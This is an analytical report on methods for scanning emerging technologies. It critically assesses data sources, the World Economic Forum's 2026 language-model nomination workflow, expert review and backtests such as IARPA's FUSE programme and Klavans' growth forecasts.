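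Machine-written sites are a newer problem. In 2023 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, had found 49 that published mostly AI-generated articles, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*. By 17 March 2026 the count had reached 3,006, as Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues report in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*. It had doubled within a year, and NewsGuard was finding 300 to 500 more sites each month, according to The Decoder. At that pace, the total would have passed 5,500 by early December 2026. NewsGuard (2026) finds the sites with an AI detector and human analysts. It sells the data, so it benefits from concern about the problem, but its count also probably misses some sites.

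Some of the first 49 sites published hundreds of articles a day. If 3,000 such sites each published 100 articles a day, they would produce 300,000 daily, compared with the nearly 400,000 stories that Media Cloud adds. Many of these sites exist to earn advertising money, so they have a reason to write about whatever is already popular, including technology. A hand-picked list of outlets keeps most of them out, but a scan of the whole web would count their articles as a sign of public interest.

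### How Google Flu Trends went wrong

Google Flu Trends shows how a signal can drift away from what it is meant to measure. In 2008 Google began estimating US flu levels from Google searches. Its engineers had tested 50 million search terms and kept the 45 that best matched past figures on doctor visits from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The estimates were available a week or two before the official figures and at first matched them closely.

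Google's flu estimates were too low during the first wave of swine flu in 2009, and Google revised the model. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, as David Lazer and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2014. In early 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. Lazer and colleagues attributed the errors partly to how Google had chosen the search terms, since some of 50 million candidates will match any past curve by chance. They also suspected changes to the search engine, which had begun to suggest related searches and so probably prompted more queries about flu. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

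Researchers discovered the drift because the CDC published an official figure every week. A scan that treats news coverage as a sign of a technology's progress has no such figure to check against, so its signal could drift for years before anyone noticed.

### Do papers lead and news follow?

Many analysts assume that a technology appears in the sources in a fixed order. In 1997 Robert Watts and Alan Porter proposed tracking a technology through databases of basic research, then engineering papers, patents, newspapers, and finally the business and popular press. Griol-Barres, Milla and Millet (2019), in *Implementación de un sistema de detección de señales débiles de futuro*, describe a similar chain, in which a journalist reports on a research paper and social media users then share the story.

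The first part of the sequence has some support. Sternfeld and colleagues found that patents using terms related to language models surged about a year and a half after preprints did, and Han and Magee found that patent clusters usually emerged after the related scientific topics. But the order can depend on whether an analyst uses a patent's filing date or its publication date. Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues filed their first CRISPR patent application on 25 May 2012, about a month before they published their paper on 28 June. The application did not become public until November 2013, 17 months after the paper.

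Many inventions can't be traced to a research paper. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced citations from 4.8 million US patents and reported in 2017 that 61% linked back to a research article, either directly or through other patents. For the other 39%, the citations contained no evidence that science had come first. In medicine, researchers usually register a clinical trial before they enrol patients, so the registry entry can appear years before the paper with the results.

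In computing, a product is often the first public sign of a new technology. Amazon was renting out computing power four years before cloud computing emerged as a research topic in Small and colleagues' data. ChatGPT was in the news within days of its release in November 2022. Preprints that combined chatbots with other techniques then multiplied, and related patents surged later, in mid-2024.

These cases suggest that the order depends mainly on who develops the technology. University researchers publish first because their careers depend on it, while a company that assembles existing parts may reveal nothing until launch day. The lag between sources also varies too much for an analyst to predict from a rise in one when another will rise.

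### When agreement between sources means something

An analyst who can't rely on any single source might flag a topic only when several agree. How well this works depends on whether the sources make the same mistakes.

Suppose a ministry scans 1,000 topics, of which 20 will turn out to matter. It uses papers, patents and news, and each source flags 80% of the topics that matter and 10% of those that don't. In the first case, the three sources' errors are independent. In the second, all three sources wrongly flag the same 49 overhyped topics, and each also wrongly flags about 49 others independently.

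| Topic goes on the list if flagged by | Important topics listed (of 20) | False alarms, independent | Precision | False alarms, half shared | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen source | 16 | 98 | 14% | 98 | 14% |
| Any of the three | 20 | 266 | 7% | 188 | 10% |
| At least two | 18 | 27 | 40% | 56 | 24% |
| All three | 10 | 1 | 91% | 49 | 17% |

If the sources make independent mistakes, requiring two of the three to agree improves both recall and precision. Requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but misses half the important topics. If half the mistakes are shared, the 49 overhyped topics pass every rule, and requiring all three sources to agree only discards good topics. If all the mistakes were shared, three sources would be no better than one.

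Some of the distortions described in earlier sections mainly affect one source. Paper mills inflate publication counts, Chinese subsidies inflated patent counts, and agency reprints inflate news counts. Funding and fashion affect all three at once. When a government announces a billion-euro programme for a technology, researchers describe their work in the programme's terms to win grants, universities file patents on the results, and press offices promote them, so all three counts rise whether or not the technology works.

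Agreement also takes time. A ministry that waits for all three sources has to wait for the slowest, which is often patents.

Combining sources with different errors helped in the case of Google Flu Trends. Lazer and colleagues compared its estimates with a simple forecast based on the CDC's own figures from previous weeks. Google's estimates were off by an average of 0.49 percentage points and the simple forecast by 0.31, while a model that used both was off by 0.23. Google's estimates had drifted badly, but they were still useful when analysts could correct them against the reliable CDC figures.

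Griol-Barres and colleagues combined papers, newspaper articles and tweets, and reported that their rankings were similar with and without the measure based on scientific journals. They saw using several sources as a better way to test results. But if journalists follow papers and social media users follow journalists, as the researchers assume, the sources would agree even when the original paper was wrong.

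### Four sources on stem cells

In *Early Identification of Emerging Research Topics through Weak Signal Analysis*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined patents, clinical data, news and papers on stem cells from 2013 to 2022. They argued that papers and patents come out too late to be enough on their own. They used BERTopic to find topics in each source for each year, then linked similar topics across years.

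They scored each topic on three features. Novelty is the average publication date of its documents, growth is the average yearly increase in their number, and coherence is the overlap between the topic's keywords in neighbouring years. A statistical procedure weighted the features separately for each source, favouring those that varied more between topics. The last two rows of the table show how many topics scored in the top fifth, and how many of those were also weak signals (rare but growing) by a version of Yoon's measures.

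| | Papers | Patents | News | Clinical data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 19,825 | 48,665 | 41,220 | 7,198 |
| Topics | 14 | 36 | 34 | 35 |
| Weight of novelty | 16% | 42% | 20% | 72% |
| Weight of growth | 57% | 8% | 28% | 14% |
| Weight of coherence | 28% | 50% | 53% | 14% |
| Topics in the top fifth | 2 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Of these, weak signals | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

"Emerging" means something different in each source. Growth accounts for more than half of a paper topic's score but only 8% of a patent topic's, so a patent topic could rank near the top with little growth.

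Tang and colleagues then checked how many of the four sources contained something similar to each of the six remaining topics. Only one topic appeared in all four, a patent topic on T-cell receptors and engineered immune cells for treating cancer and autoimmune disease. It had ranked seventh among the 36 patent topics, the lowest rank that qualified.

To validate this topic, they compared its keywords with those of ten reports on stem cells from 2020 to 2025. The similarity averaged 0.34, against 0.11 for three comparison topics. They also cited a 2023 paper and a US regulator's guidance on similar therapies.

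This is weak evidence that the method gives early warning. US regulators approved the first cancer treatment based on engineered T cells in 2017, halfway through the period the data covered, so specialists didn't need a scan to find the field in 2022. The topic's keywords also include "lettuce", "hair" and "follicle", which suggests that the software had mixed unrelated patents into it. Tang and colleagues compared two of the six flagged topics with the reports, and only this one did well. The other, on cell stress and cell death, was also one of the three comparison topics, and its similarity to the reports was only 0.12, no better than the baseline.

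They also didn't run the same scan on patents alone. Since the winning topic came from patents, the other three sources helped only to choose it from the six. Their method may still be better than a single-source scan, but the study doesn't test that.

### From patents to job advertisements

Company documents can add evidence of commercial use, which news covers only patchily. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2024) linked patents to companies' quarterly earnings calls with investors and to online job advertisements. Its forerunner, *The Geography of New Technologies* (Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, 2020), also used newspapers but covered only 20 technologies.

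Kalyani and colleagues began with 17 million two-word phrases from about three million patents by US inventors. They removed any phrase that appeared in a large sample of English from before 1970, which left 1.5 million, then kept the 36,563 that occurred in heavily cited patents. Many of these described new problems, such as "greenhouse gases", or management ideas, such as "performance metrics", so the team filtered them out using the section headings of Wikipedia articles. Research assistants who classified a sample by hand agreed with the filter 73% of the time. Dropping technologies whose patenting had not accelerated since 1976 left 1,286.

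The team gave each technology an "emergence year", the first year in which it had at least 100 patents, weighted by citations, followed by five years of growth of at least 10% a year. By this definition, machine learning emerged in 1994 and the mobile phone in 1985. The team smoothed the counts by averaging each year with the two before and the two after, so nobody could calculate an emergence year until at least seven years later. The citation counts and Wikipedia articles also reflect what became important afterwards. The method is therefore useful for studying the history of technologies, but not for finding new ones.

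It does show how much patents leave out. The team searched 321,373 calls from 2002 to 2019, and also found 51 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned at least one of the technologies.

| Calls that mention the technology | Examples | Average patents | Average job advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | smartphone, machine learning | 7,682 | 141,634 |
| 10 to 99 | pulse oximeter, liquid chromatograph | 4,287 | 26,128 |
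| Fewer than 10 | ultrasonic horn, suction filtration | 3,005 | 1,165 |

Technologies in the top group had 2.6 times as many patents as those in the bottom group, but 122 times as many job advertisements. Patent counts alone would have given only a weak indication of which technologies businesses were going to adopt. The number of calls that mentioned a technology explained 57% of the variation in job advertisement counts, which is a close match given that different people write the two kinds of document for different readers.

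Some of the match may still reflect fashion, because a company that calls itself an AI business to investors may also do so when it recruits. Kalyani and colleagues reduced this effect by ignoring the first and last 50 words of each advertisement, where employers usually describe themselves. In a hand-checked sample, this cut the share of mentions that described the company instead of the job from 16% to 4%. Of the remaining mentions, 91% concerned a task the new employee would perform.

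Job advertisements don't show whether anyone filled the post, or how many jobs a technology eliminated. Employers can also stop naming a technology because it has become common. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation", and Kalyani and colleagues give electricity and air-conditioning as examples.

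## What do experts add to a machine-made list?

People still have to decide which of a scan's results to publish, however many sources it combines. At the Joint Research Centre, analysts delete typos and rebuild searches by hand. The World Economic Forum gives outside experts a larger role in choosing its annual list of ten emerging technologies, and it changed that role in 2026.

Until the 2026 edition, people made the nominations for the World Economic Forum's list of emerging technologies. The 2024 survey brought in more than 300 valid nominations from 29 countries, and software helped to screen them, according to *Top 10 Emerging Technologies of 2024* (2024). The survey for *Top 10 Emerging Technologies of 2025* (2025) brought in more than 250. For *Top 10 Emerging Technologies of 2026* (2026), language models made the nominations and experts did much of the screening.

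### From 1,200 technologies to ten

Frontiers, the scientific publisher that produces the list with the Forum, built the new workflow. A language model proposed up to ten technologies for each of eight academic fields and 13 industry sectors. Frontiers used three models: GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Running each model once per field or sector would give at most 630 nominations (21 × 10 × 3). The Forum reports more than 1,200 and doesn't explain the difference, so Frontiers presumably ran some prompts more than once or divided the fields further.

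| Cut | Basis for the decision | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 to about 80 | Trend scores, the Forum's own topic experts, removal of technologies on earlier lists | 1 in 15 |
| 80 to 20 | Advice from researchers, each on their own field | 1 in 4 |
| 20 to 10 | Advisory council vote, with scores for impact and business traction | 1 in 2 |

The prompts for nominations had already excluded theoretical proposals before the first cut, because they required every technology to be realistic and applicable. That suits the Forum's list, which is meant for technologies it expects to have real-world impact within three to five years. But the same prompt in 1994 would have excluded quantum computing, which then existed only on paper.

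The models' training data ended in early 2025 at the latest, so anything newer had to come from the data that Frontiers supplied on its own articles and industry news. Much of what Frontiers publishes is in medicine, the life sciences and psychology, and a computing technique that researchers present only at conferences would barely appear in it. Frontiers also had influence in 2024 and 2025, when its journal editors nominated technologies. Having three models check one another helps to catch things that a single model makes up, but all three learned from much of the same public text and probably overlook many of the same things.

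The cut to 80 relied partly on a "trendiness" score, which measures how often a technology's key concepts appeared in academic articles over ten years. The score has the weaknesses of any word count and would undervalue a technology that companies develop without publishing. The Forum also excluded technologies that had appeared in its 13 earlier editions. A technology that it listed too early, say in 2015, can't return when it is ready, so the ten are not meant to be the most promising technologies overall.

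This cut accounts for 94% of all rejections, and the outside researchers saw only the technologies that survived it. They then spent two months advising on the technologies nearest to their own fields, where they know most but also have colleagues, grants and rivals. A researcher who advises only on batteries can't say whether the weakest battery on the list is a better choice than the strongest vaccine.

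The last 20 technologies received two more scores. The impact score, from 1 to 5, rises with the number of broad social challenges a technology might address, so a cure for one disease could score below a mildly useful material with many applications. The business traction score uses data from CB Insights, a company that tracks start-ups and investment:

traction = 0.45 × funding + 0.30 × number of active companies + 0.25 × recent acceleration

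Each component runs from 0 to 100, after a logarithm that keeps a few huge investments from dominating. Suppose an established technology scores 80 for funding, 80 for companies and 20 for acceleration. Its traction is 36 + 24 + 5 = 65. A young technology that scores 20, 20 and 100 gets 9 + 6 + 25 = 40. Three-quarters of the score rewards size, so a small technology can't catch up however fast it grows. Investors have also already found any technology that scores well, so a high score gives less early warning.

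The advisory council didn't have to follow these scores. Its members first sent in anonymous assessments, then discussed the technologies and voted in two 90-minute meetings in February 2026, an average of nine minutes for each of the 20 technologies. This is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see what the others think and revise their answers. The method reduces the pressure to agree with the most senior person, though the discussion brings some of it back. Members could also propose "wildcards", the only way to add a technology that the models had missed, but the Forum doesn't report whether any wildcard reached the final ten.

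Xinhua's *Les dix technologies émergentes de 2026 dévoilées lors du Forum d'été* (2026) gives the result:

- electric vehicles and buildings that feed stored power back to the grid
- direct extraction of lithium from brine
- materials that cool buildings without using energy
- destruction of PFAS, the "forever chemicals"
- precision fermentation, which uses microbes to make food ingredients and medicines
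- drug delivery by exosomes, particles that cells use to carry material
- personalised mRNA cancer vaccines
- quantum simulation for drug discovery
- world models, AI systems that predict what will happen in real-world situations
- lattice-based cryptography, which should resist quantum computers

Several of these were well known. Patients have injected insulin made by engineered microbes since the 1980s, and the US government published standards for lattice-based cryptography in 2024. The language models may not be the cause, because the Forum's 2025 definition already included established technologies with new uses. The Forum replaced the expert survey with the new workflow. Running both for a year would have shown what the models added or lost.

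### Software against experts in renewable energy

The Joint Research Centre has made such a comparison for photovoltaics. At a workshop in December 2016, it asked experts to list emerging solar technologies (Moro, Aycart and colleagues, 2017, *First Workshop on Identification of Future Emerging Technologies for Low Carbon Energy*). Moro, Boelman and colleagues (2018), in *A bibliometric-based technique to identify emerging photovoltaic technologies in a comparative assessment*, then looked for the same technologies among keywords that the Centre's TIM software had extracted from scientific publications. The software ranked the more established technologies highly, namely dye-sensitised, organic and perovskite cells. The newest ideas, such as "hot carrier" cells, which capture electrons before they lose their energy as heat, appeared much less often.

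Moro, Joanny and Moretti, in *Emerging technologies in the renewable energy sector*, extended the test to four sectors. Expert panels had named 50 technologies between 2016 and 2018, and the team assigned each technology at least one marker keyword. They used TIM to collect documents from 2012 to 2018 and to rank the keywords, separately by how many documents listed them as author keywords and by a version of TF-IDF. They counted how many of the experts' technologies appeared among the top 300 keywords, which an analyst can read in about a week.

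| Sector | Documents | Technologies named by experts | Found by frequency | Found by TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photovoltaics | 32,691 | 17 | 11 | 10 |
| Wind | 14,500 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| Ocean and tidal | 1,966 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Hydropower | 2,695 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | | 50 | 24 | 24 |

Each ranking found just under half. Reading 600 keywords instead of 300 would have raised the totals only to 31 and 30.

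Moro and colleagues attribute the differences between sectors to vocabulary. Solar researchers use distinctive names such as "perovskite" and "kesterite", while new ideas in wind and hydropower often go by ordinary phrases such as "load reduction" and "air injection". This fits the results well. They also argue that TF-IDF suits some sectors and plain frequency others, but the two rankings differ by a single technology in every sector, which is too little to support that. (The gap for ocean energy was larger on another measure, which adds up the ranks.)

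The software missed hot carrier cells, which came about 940th by frequency, and solar cells made from semiconductor foils, which it didn't find at all. Kites that generate wind power ranked about 820th by frequency but 220th by TF-IDF, so whether an analyst would have seen them depended on which ranking they used.

The figure of one half is probably too high. The marker for thermophotovoltaics, which turn radiated heat into electricity, was "photovoltaic thermal". That phrase normally means a solar panel that also heats water, so the software may have been credited with finding a different technology. The team also knew which keywords to look for. An analyst without the experts' list would have to pick them out from irrelevant terms such as "malaysia" and "malta", the 298th and 299th keywords in one ocean energy list.

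It is harder to say what the experts missed, because their lists served as the answer key. The software got no credit for finding a promising technology that no panel had named. To show how much the choice of panel matters, *The use of text mining for technology foresight* (Moro, 2021) gives a hypothetical example in which the same software output finds 57% of one group's technologies and 71% of another's. Moro also warns that most mainstream solar experts work on fairly mature technologies and can overlook those at an early stage. Neither study checked which technologies later succeeded, so both measure agreement with a panel, not accuracy.

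The difference in cost is clearer. Each expert review took six to eight person-months, spread over about four months, plus €20,000 to €30,000 for the workshop. An analyst could design a search and read the top 300 keywords in less than two weeks. The search found half of the experts' list for about a tenth of the cost, which is good value for a first pass, but it missed several of the earliest ideas.

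### What foresight practitioners say about AI

In the mid-2025 survey by the OECD and World Economic Forum, about two-thirds of the 167 respondents used AI in their work. Of these users, 63% used it for writing scenarios and 60% for horizon scanning, so about 40% of all respondents used it for scanning.

Users most often named saving time as a benefit (39%), followed by handling large amounts of data (17%). Those who used AI only for simple research tasks put the gain at about 10–15%. Users worried most often about the quality of the output (30%), which they found unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. They also worried about hidden sources and reasoning (12%), which turned their work into fact-checking, and about bias towards English-language, Western and historical material (10%). Only 27% said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines.

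Respondents also thought AI was poor at finding unknown or unlikely developments, because it draws on existing knowledge. The Forum published these views in November 2025, at about the time it was handing its nominations to language models. People whose work AI might replace have reason to doubt it, but language models' weak results on open-ended scientific forecasting are consistent with the respondents' view.

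### What experts know, and what they prefer

*A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, in which 14 professionals chose the issues, argues that experts know things nobody has put online, can supply context, and can raise subjects that have no established keyword yet. Experts can also reject false alarms quickly. For example, a fragrance chemist would have seen at once that the cluster on terpene alcohols in Small and colleagues' list came from one journal issue.

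However, experts often prefer what they already know. Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019), in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, returned to a foresight study of medical devices five years later and found both false alarms and misses. They blame cognitive and motivational biases, particularly the experts' difficulty in thinking about functions instead of existing devices. For example, someone who starts from existing blood sugar meters will tend to imagine a smaller meter and may overlook other ways to measure blood sugar, such as a sensor worn on the skin. The study covers only one exercise in one industry, and the researchers already knew the outcomes when they diagnosed the biases.

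*Expert biases in technology foresight* (Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni, 2020) covers a longer list of biases, including overconfidence, wishful thinking and anchoring, which means staying too close to the first figure or idea one sees. When experts edit a machine's list, the list is the anchor, so they will argue about the 80 technologies on it and spend less time on what is missing.

The procedure can also favour the familiar. CSET's *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* proposes that an organisation start with its own papers, find the research clusters that contain them, and ask experts what the most active clusters might mean for it. CSET concedes that data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions. Its method keeps the results relevant, but a defence ministry that has never worked on a subject will start its search elsewhere. At a workshop described by the EU Policy Lab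 (2026), participants picked the signals that resonated with them before voting on priorities, and people are more likely to respond to a signal they already understand.

"Expert" can also mean very different things. *BackTrend* (2026), a test of whether AI can predict weak signals in AI research, used a postdoctoral researcher and a fourth-year doctoral student to confirm that the signals were real. A second-year doctoral student and a master's student rated the models' predictions. All four co-wrote the paper, so they had a stake in the result, though they may well have judged carefully.

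Experts seem more useful for explaining why a candidate is wrong than for supplying the whole list. The European Commission's *(Dis)Entangling the Future* describes a 2024 scan of quantum technologies in which organisers gathered signals from experts, a literature review and text mining before a panel judged them all. This mix lets experts and software each add candidates the other would miss.

### Whose success is it?

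Mixing the two makes it hard to tell which of them worked. Suppose two ministries each scan 1,000 topics, of which 50 will turn out to matter. In each, software picks 100 topics and experts cut these to a final list of ten:

| | Ministry A | Ministry B |
|---|---|---|
| Important topics among the software's 100 | 5 | 40 |
| Important topics among the experts' ten | 4 | 4 |
| Precision of the final list | 40% | 40% |

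Both final lists are eight times better than chance, which would give 5%. In ministry A the software's list was no better than a random draw, and the experts found four of the five important topics in it. In ministry B the software's list was excellent, and the experts could have done as well by choosing ten topics from it at random. If each ministry publishes only its final ten, an outsider can't tell the two cases apart, and a company that sells the software could cite both as proof that it works.

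To tell the two apart, a ministry has to save the software's full list before anyone edits it, then follow all 100 topics along with 100 drawn at random. Ministry A would find about five important topics in each set, while ministry B would find 40 in the software's list and five in the random set. Following the topics that the experts rejected would also show whether their choices improved the list. For the Forum's 2026 list, this would mean keeping the 1,200 nominations, the 80 and the 20, and marking any wildcards.

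Few scans publish records like these. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* notes that the field has no standard guidance on reporting how scanners identify, select and prioritise health technologies. In *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning*, O'Keefe et al. propose a minimum set of details to report whenever a scan uses AI, but they present it as their own judgement, not a consensus.

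## Do the flagged topics go on to grow?

A ministry that saves its full list of flagged topics today must wait years to learn which ones mattered. Researchers can get an answer sooner with a backtest, running a method on documents from before some past date and comparing its output with what happened next. They usually check whether people kept writing about the flagged topics. In the published tests people mostly did, but many of those topics were already large or growing, so the headline figures overstate how well the methods work.

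### How to build a backtest

A team can test whether its software would have been useful at the end of 2015 by giving it only documents from before that date, taking the 50 highest-ranked topics, and checking whether they had grown by the end of 2018. The cutoff date, the number of topics and the length of the follow-up can each change the result.

A good result from a single cut-off date may be luck. A scan of computing research that stops at 2012 will probably look good, because deep learning took off around then and many related topics grew with it. Running the test at several dates shows whether the method also works in ordinary years. The time allowed for growth matters too. Porter and colleagues used three years to test their emergence score, reasoning that popular terms would stay popular for a year or so anyway, and that after more than three years an emerging field would have changed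 too much for a fair test.

The outcome measure often decides which topics count as successes. In this invented example, each measure picks a different kind of topic:

| Topic | Papers, 2013–2015 | Papers, 2016–2018 | Papers added | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 10% |
| B | 100 | 160 | 60 | 60% |
| C | 5 | 20 | 15 | 300% |

Topic A easily ranks first if success is measured by the number of papers in the later period, but a method that only listed the biggest topics would score well on that measure without detecting anything. Measuring percentage growth instead puts topic C first, but among thousands of topics with five papers each, some will grow that much by chance.

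The team also needs a comparison group, because growth in 60% of the flagged topics is weak evidence that the flagging works if 55% of the unflagged topics grew too. The most useful comparison is often with a simple rule, such as listing the topics that grew most in the previous year. If the software does no better than that rule, the team can use the rule instead.

A backtest needs a copy of the database from the cut-off date, for papers as well as patents. The map of science that Klavans, Boyack and Murdick built in 2013 contained 2.16 million Scopus papers from 2011 and 2.17 million from 2012, a rise of 0.5% (*A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, 2020). By 2018 Scopus had added another 155,000 papers from 2011 and 247,000 from 2012, which increased the rise to 4.4%. A backtest on today's Scopus therefore includes papers that no analyst could have found there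 at the time.

### What FUSE set out to do

FUSE, the US intelligence research programme, ran from 2011 to 2017 and was probably the most ambitious attempt to test scanning methods. Its central hypothesis, according to IARPA's *FUSE*, was that emerging technologies leave recognisable traces in published papers and patents. In a presentation to prospective bidders, also titled *FUSE*, the programme's first manager described analysts who needed months to assess a single technical area (Murdick, 2010). IARPA wanted software that could assess every area within 24 hours of each monthly update, in several languages, and show analysts the evidence for each alert.

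The original plan relied on expert judgement. IARPA would prepare case studies of technologies since 1980, including some that had not emerged, and see where each team's software ranked them. Experts would also review the top of each team's list. The targets were for the experts to judge more than 60% of the top areas worth a close look after 33 months, and more than 80% after 48 months. This would have been a useful test of whether the software could find areas that interested experts, but experts can't confirm in advance that an area will matter.

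Murdick and colleagues (2020) report that the programme's main difficulty was defining success. Teams compared their rankings with expert opinion, and later with how often documents went on to use the ranked terms. Growth rates fluctuated widely when counts were small, results depended on where the programme drew the line between emerging and not emerging, and information from the future leaked into the data used to train the software.

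McKeown, Daume and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features*, who worked on one of the funded teams, give a formula that the programme used to score what happened to each term:

outcome = (1 − r ÷ f) × (1 − 1 ÷ f)

Here *r* is the average number of papers a year that used the term up to the forecast date, and *f* is the same average up to a later date. Both give more weight to recent years. The outcome is zero if *f* is less than 1 or less than *r*. A term that rises from 2 papers a year to 10 scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A rise from 100 to 200 scores 0.50, as does a rise from 0 to 2.

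The formula counts only papers in *Science*, *Nature* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, so a manufacturing technique that engineers discuss only in engineering journals would score zero even if factories adopted it widely.

McKeown and colleagues used data up to 2003 to forecast the outcomes of 5,923 terms in 2007. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.39 with the actual outcomes, so they explained about 15% of the variation. Software with access to the full text of some papers did better than software limited to details such as authors and citations, which had a correlation of 0.32.

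Even 0.39 probably overstates how well the model would do in a real scan. The team trained it on 90% of the terms and tested it on the rest. The model was not trained on the outcomes of the test terms, but it learned from what had happened to the others by 2007, which no forecaster in 2003 could have known. The team also dropped terms that were rare in its collection, on the grounds that they never emerged in the years it covered. A real scan would have had to sort through many such terms without knowing they would not emerge.

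*Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents* (Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues) describes software that another team, at the defence company BAE Systems, built to scan millions of papers and patents in English and Chinese. IARPA's public page on FUSE gives no accuracy figures, and no team-by-team results for the whole programme seem to be public. According to *Keeping Pace with the Frontier* (Murdick and Klavans, 2026), no team fully met the accuracy requirements.

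### Does a high emergence score predict growth?

Porter and colleagues followed FUSE in judging terms by their prominence three years later. They scored terms using ten years of data, then counted how many records used each term in the last three of those years and in the three years that followed. The table gives the average number of records per term in each period. The last column is the later average divided by the earlier one.

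| Field | Emergence score | Terms | Records, last three years | Records, next three years | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big data | above 2 | 29 | 120.9 | 208.7 | ×1.73 |
| | 1 to 2 | 50 | 38.1 | 52.2 | ×1.37 |
| | 0 to 1 | 486 | 13.1 | 17.1 | ×1.31 |
| | below 0 | 505 | 10.7 | 16.0 | ×1.50 |
| Dye-sensitised solar cells | above 2 | 70 | 48.2 | 149.7 | ×3.11 |
| | below 0 | 683 | 14.5 | 37.1 | ×2.56 |
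| Non-linear programming | above 2 | 25 | 13.8 | 15.8 | ×1.14 |
| | 1 to 2 | 35 | 7.4 | 8.2 | ×1.11 |
| | 0 to 1 | 79 | 5.1 | 5.3 | ×1.05 |
| | below 0 | 129 | 3.5 | 4.7 | ×1.34 |

Porter and colleagues emphasise that high-scoring terms on big data averaged 208.7 records in the next three years, 13 times as many as terms that scored below zero. But the high-scoring terms had already been 11 times as common as the low-scoring terms in the previous three years, so most of the gap existed before the test began, and terms do well on the test mostly because they were already common.

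Growth is a fairer measure, and the score performed much worse on it. High-scoring terms grew somewhat faster than negative-scoring ones in two fields and more slowly in non-linear programming. In big data, terms that scored between 0 and 2 also grew more slowly than those that scored below zero.

Chance can explain some of this. A term scores high partly because its latest counts were high, and in a small field some of those counts were high by chance. Chance usually doesn't raise the counts as much over the next three years, so the term's growth slows. Some terms with negative scores had counts that were low by chance in the same years, and those counts recover.

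Porter and colleagues ran the big data test before the database had finished indexing 2016, which lowers the measured growth of every group. One term may also have strongly affected the top group's average. "Big data" itself appeared in 622 records over the ten years, while the 29 top terms together appeared about 3,500 times in the last three of those years.

A better test would match each high-scoring term with a low-scoring one that was equally common. If the high-scoring terms still grew faster, the score would add information beyond a plain count. Porter and colleagues considered growth ratios but found that these depended heavily on how fast the whole field was growing, and chose prominence instead. They also report that in early work on flash memory and light-emitting diodes, the terms their method picked did not attract strong research activity afterwards.

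### A contest with thirteen teams

Developers who test their own method can keep adjusting it until it works on the test data. A contest with hidden answers prevents this, and the group behind the emergence score ran one in 2019. Porter, Youtie and colleagues (2018) announced it in *Contest* and offered their own score as a starting point for others to improve on.

Entrants first received three practice data sets, each covering 12 years, so that they could develop a method on ten years of data and check it against the last two. In April 2019 the organisers sent out ten years of abstracts on synthetic biology, in which researchers redesign organisms or build new biological parts. Teams had nine days to submit a list of topics they expected researchers to pursue over the following two years. Thirteen teams took part and used at least 19 methods, including clustering, embeddings and analyses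 of citations and research networks (Porter, Chiavetta and Newman, 2020, *Measuring tech emergence*).

According to VPInstitute's *Measuring Tech Emergence*, the contest's website, the judges compared each list with the terms whose use had grown fast. To choose the winner, they also considered what share of each list had grown fast, how much those terms had grown, how common they were and how useful they seemed, and they assessed the model behind the list. A team from Wuhan University won, and one from Beijing University of Technology came second.

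The organisers announced the winners about two months after sending out the data, so the two years that teams were predicting must have been over, or nearly over, when they made their predictions. Some teams added outside data, and anybody who followed synthetic biology would have had some idea of what had become popular. The organisers say several entrants did rather well, but their website gives no scores, so it is unclear whether the best team could beat a simple rule, such as listing the terms that had grown most in the tenth year.

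### Forecasting growth across all of science

Klavans and colleagues tested their forecasts on a much larger scale. They used direct citation to divide the papers in Scopus into roughly 100,000 "research communities", each a cluster of papers on a particular problem, and forecast which ones would grow exceptionally over the next three years.

To count as exceptional, a community's share of all papers had to grow by more than 8% a year, measured from the year its share had peaked to three years after the forecast. Measuring from the peak prevents a community from qualifying just by recovering from a bad year.

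They borrowed their standard of success from weather forecasting. By their account, forecasters who predict a major storm three days ahead are right about one time in three, and they miss about half of the storms that occur. That is a precision of 33% and a recall of 50%. A measure called the critical success index combines the two:

critical success index = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms + misses)

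If forecasters predict 30 storms, and 10 of those and 10 others occur, the index is 10 ÷ (10 correct forecasts + 20 false alarms + 10 missed storms) = 25%. FUSE adopted this benchmark after consulting the people who would use its software.

The forecast itself is a weighted sum of four indicators, after adjustments that put them on the same scale:

score = 0.29 × stage + 0.47 × youth of papers + 0.10 × change in youth of references + 0.11 × papers in leading journals

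Stage is 1 ÷ (years since the community's peak + 1), so a community that peaks in the forecast year gets the highest value. Youth measures how recent the community's papers are, and the third indicator rises when authors start citing newer work than before. Community size added almost nothing to the forecast.

The table shows the forecasts made from 2014 data for communities with at least 20 papers that year. The base rate, calculated from the team's counts, is the share of communities that grew exceptionally. Random guessing would achieve this precision.

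| Field | Communities | Base rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 2,451 | 5.7% | 46% | 68% |
| Computing | 3,261 | 5.3% | 43% | 65% |
| Biochemistry | 2,685 | 3.6% | 42% | 62% |
| Basic physics | 877 | 1.1% | 36% | 50% |
| Medicine | 5,466 | 2.1% | 35% | 51% |
| Engineering | 2,907 | 5.6% | 34% | 50% |
| Infectious disease | 971 | 2.2% | 31% | 43% |
| Sustainability | 3,618 | 3.7% | 31% | 46% |
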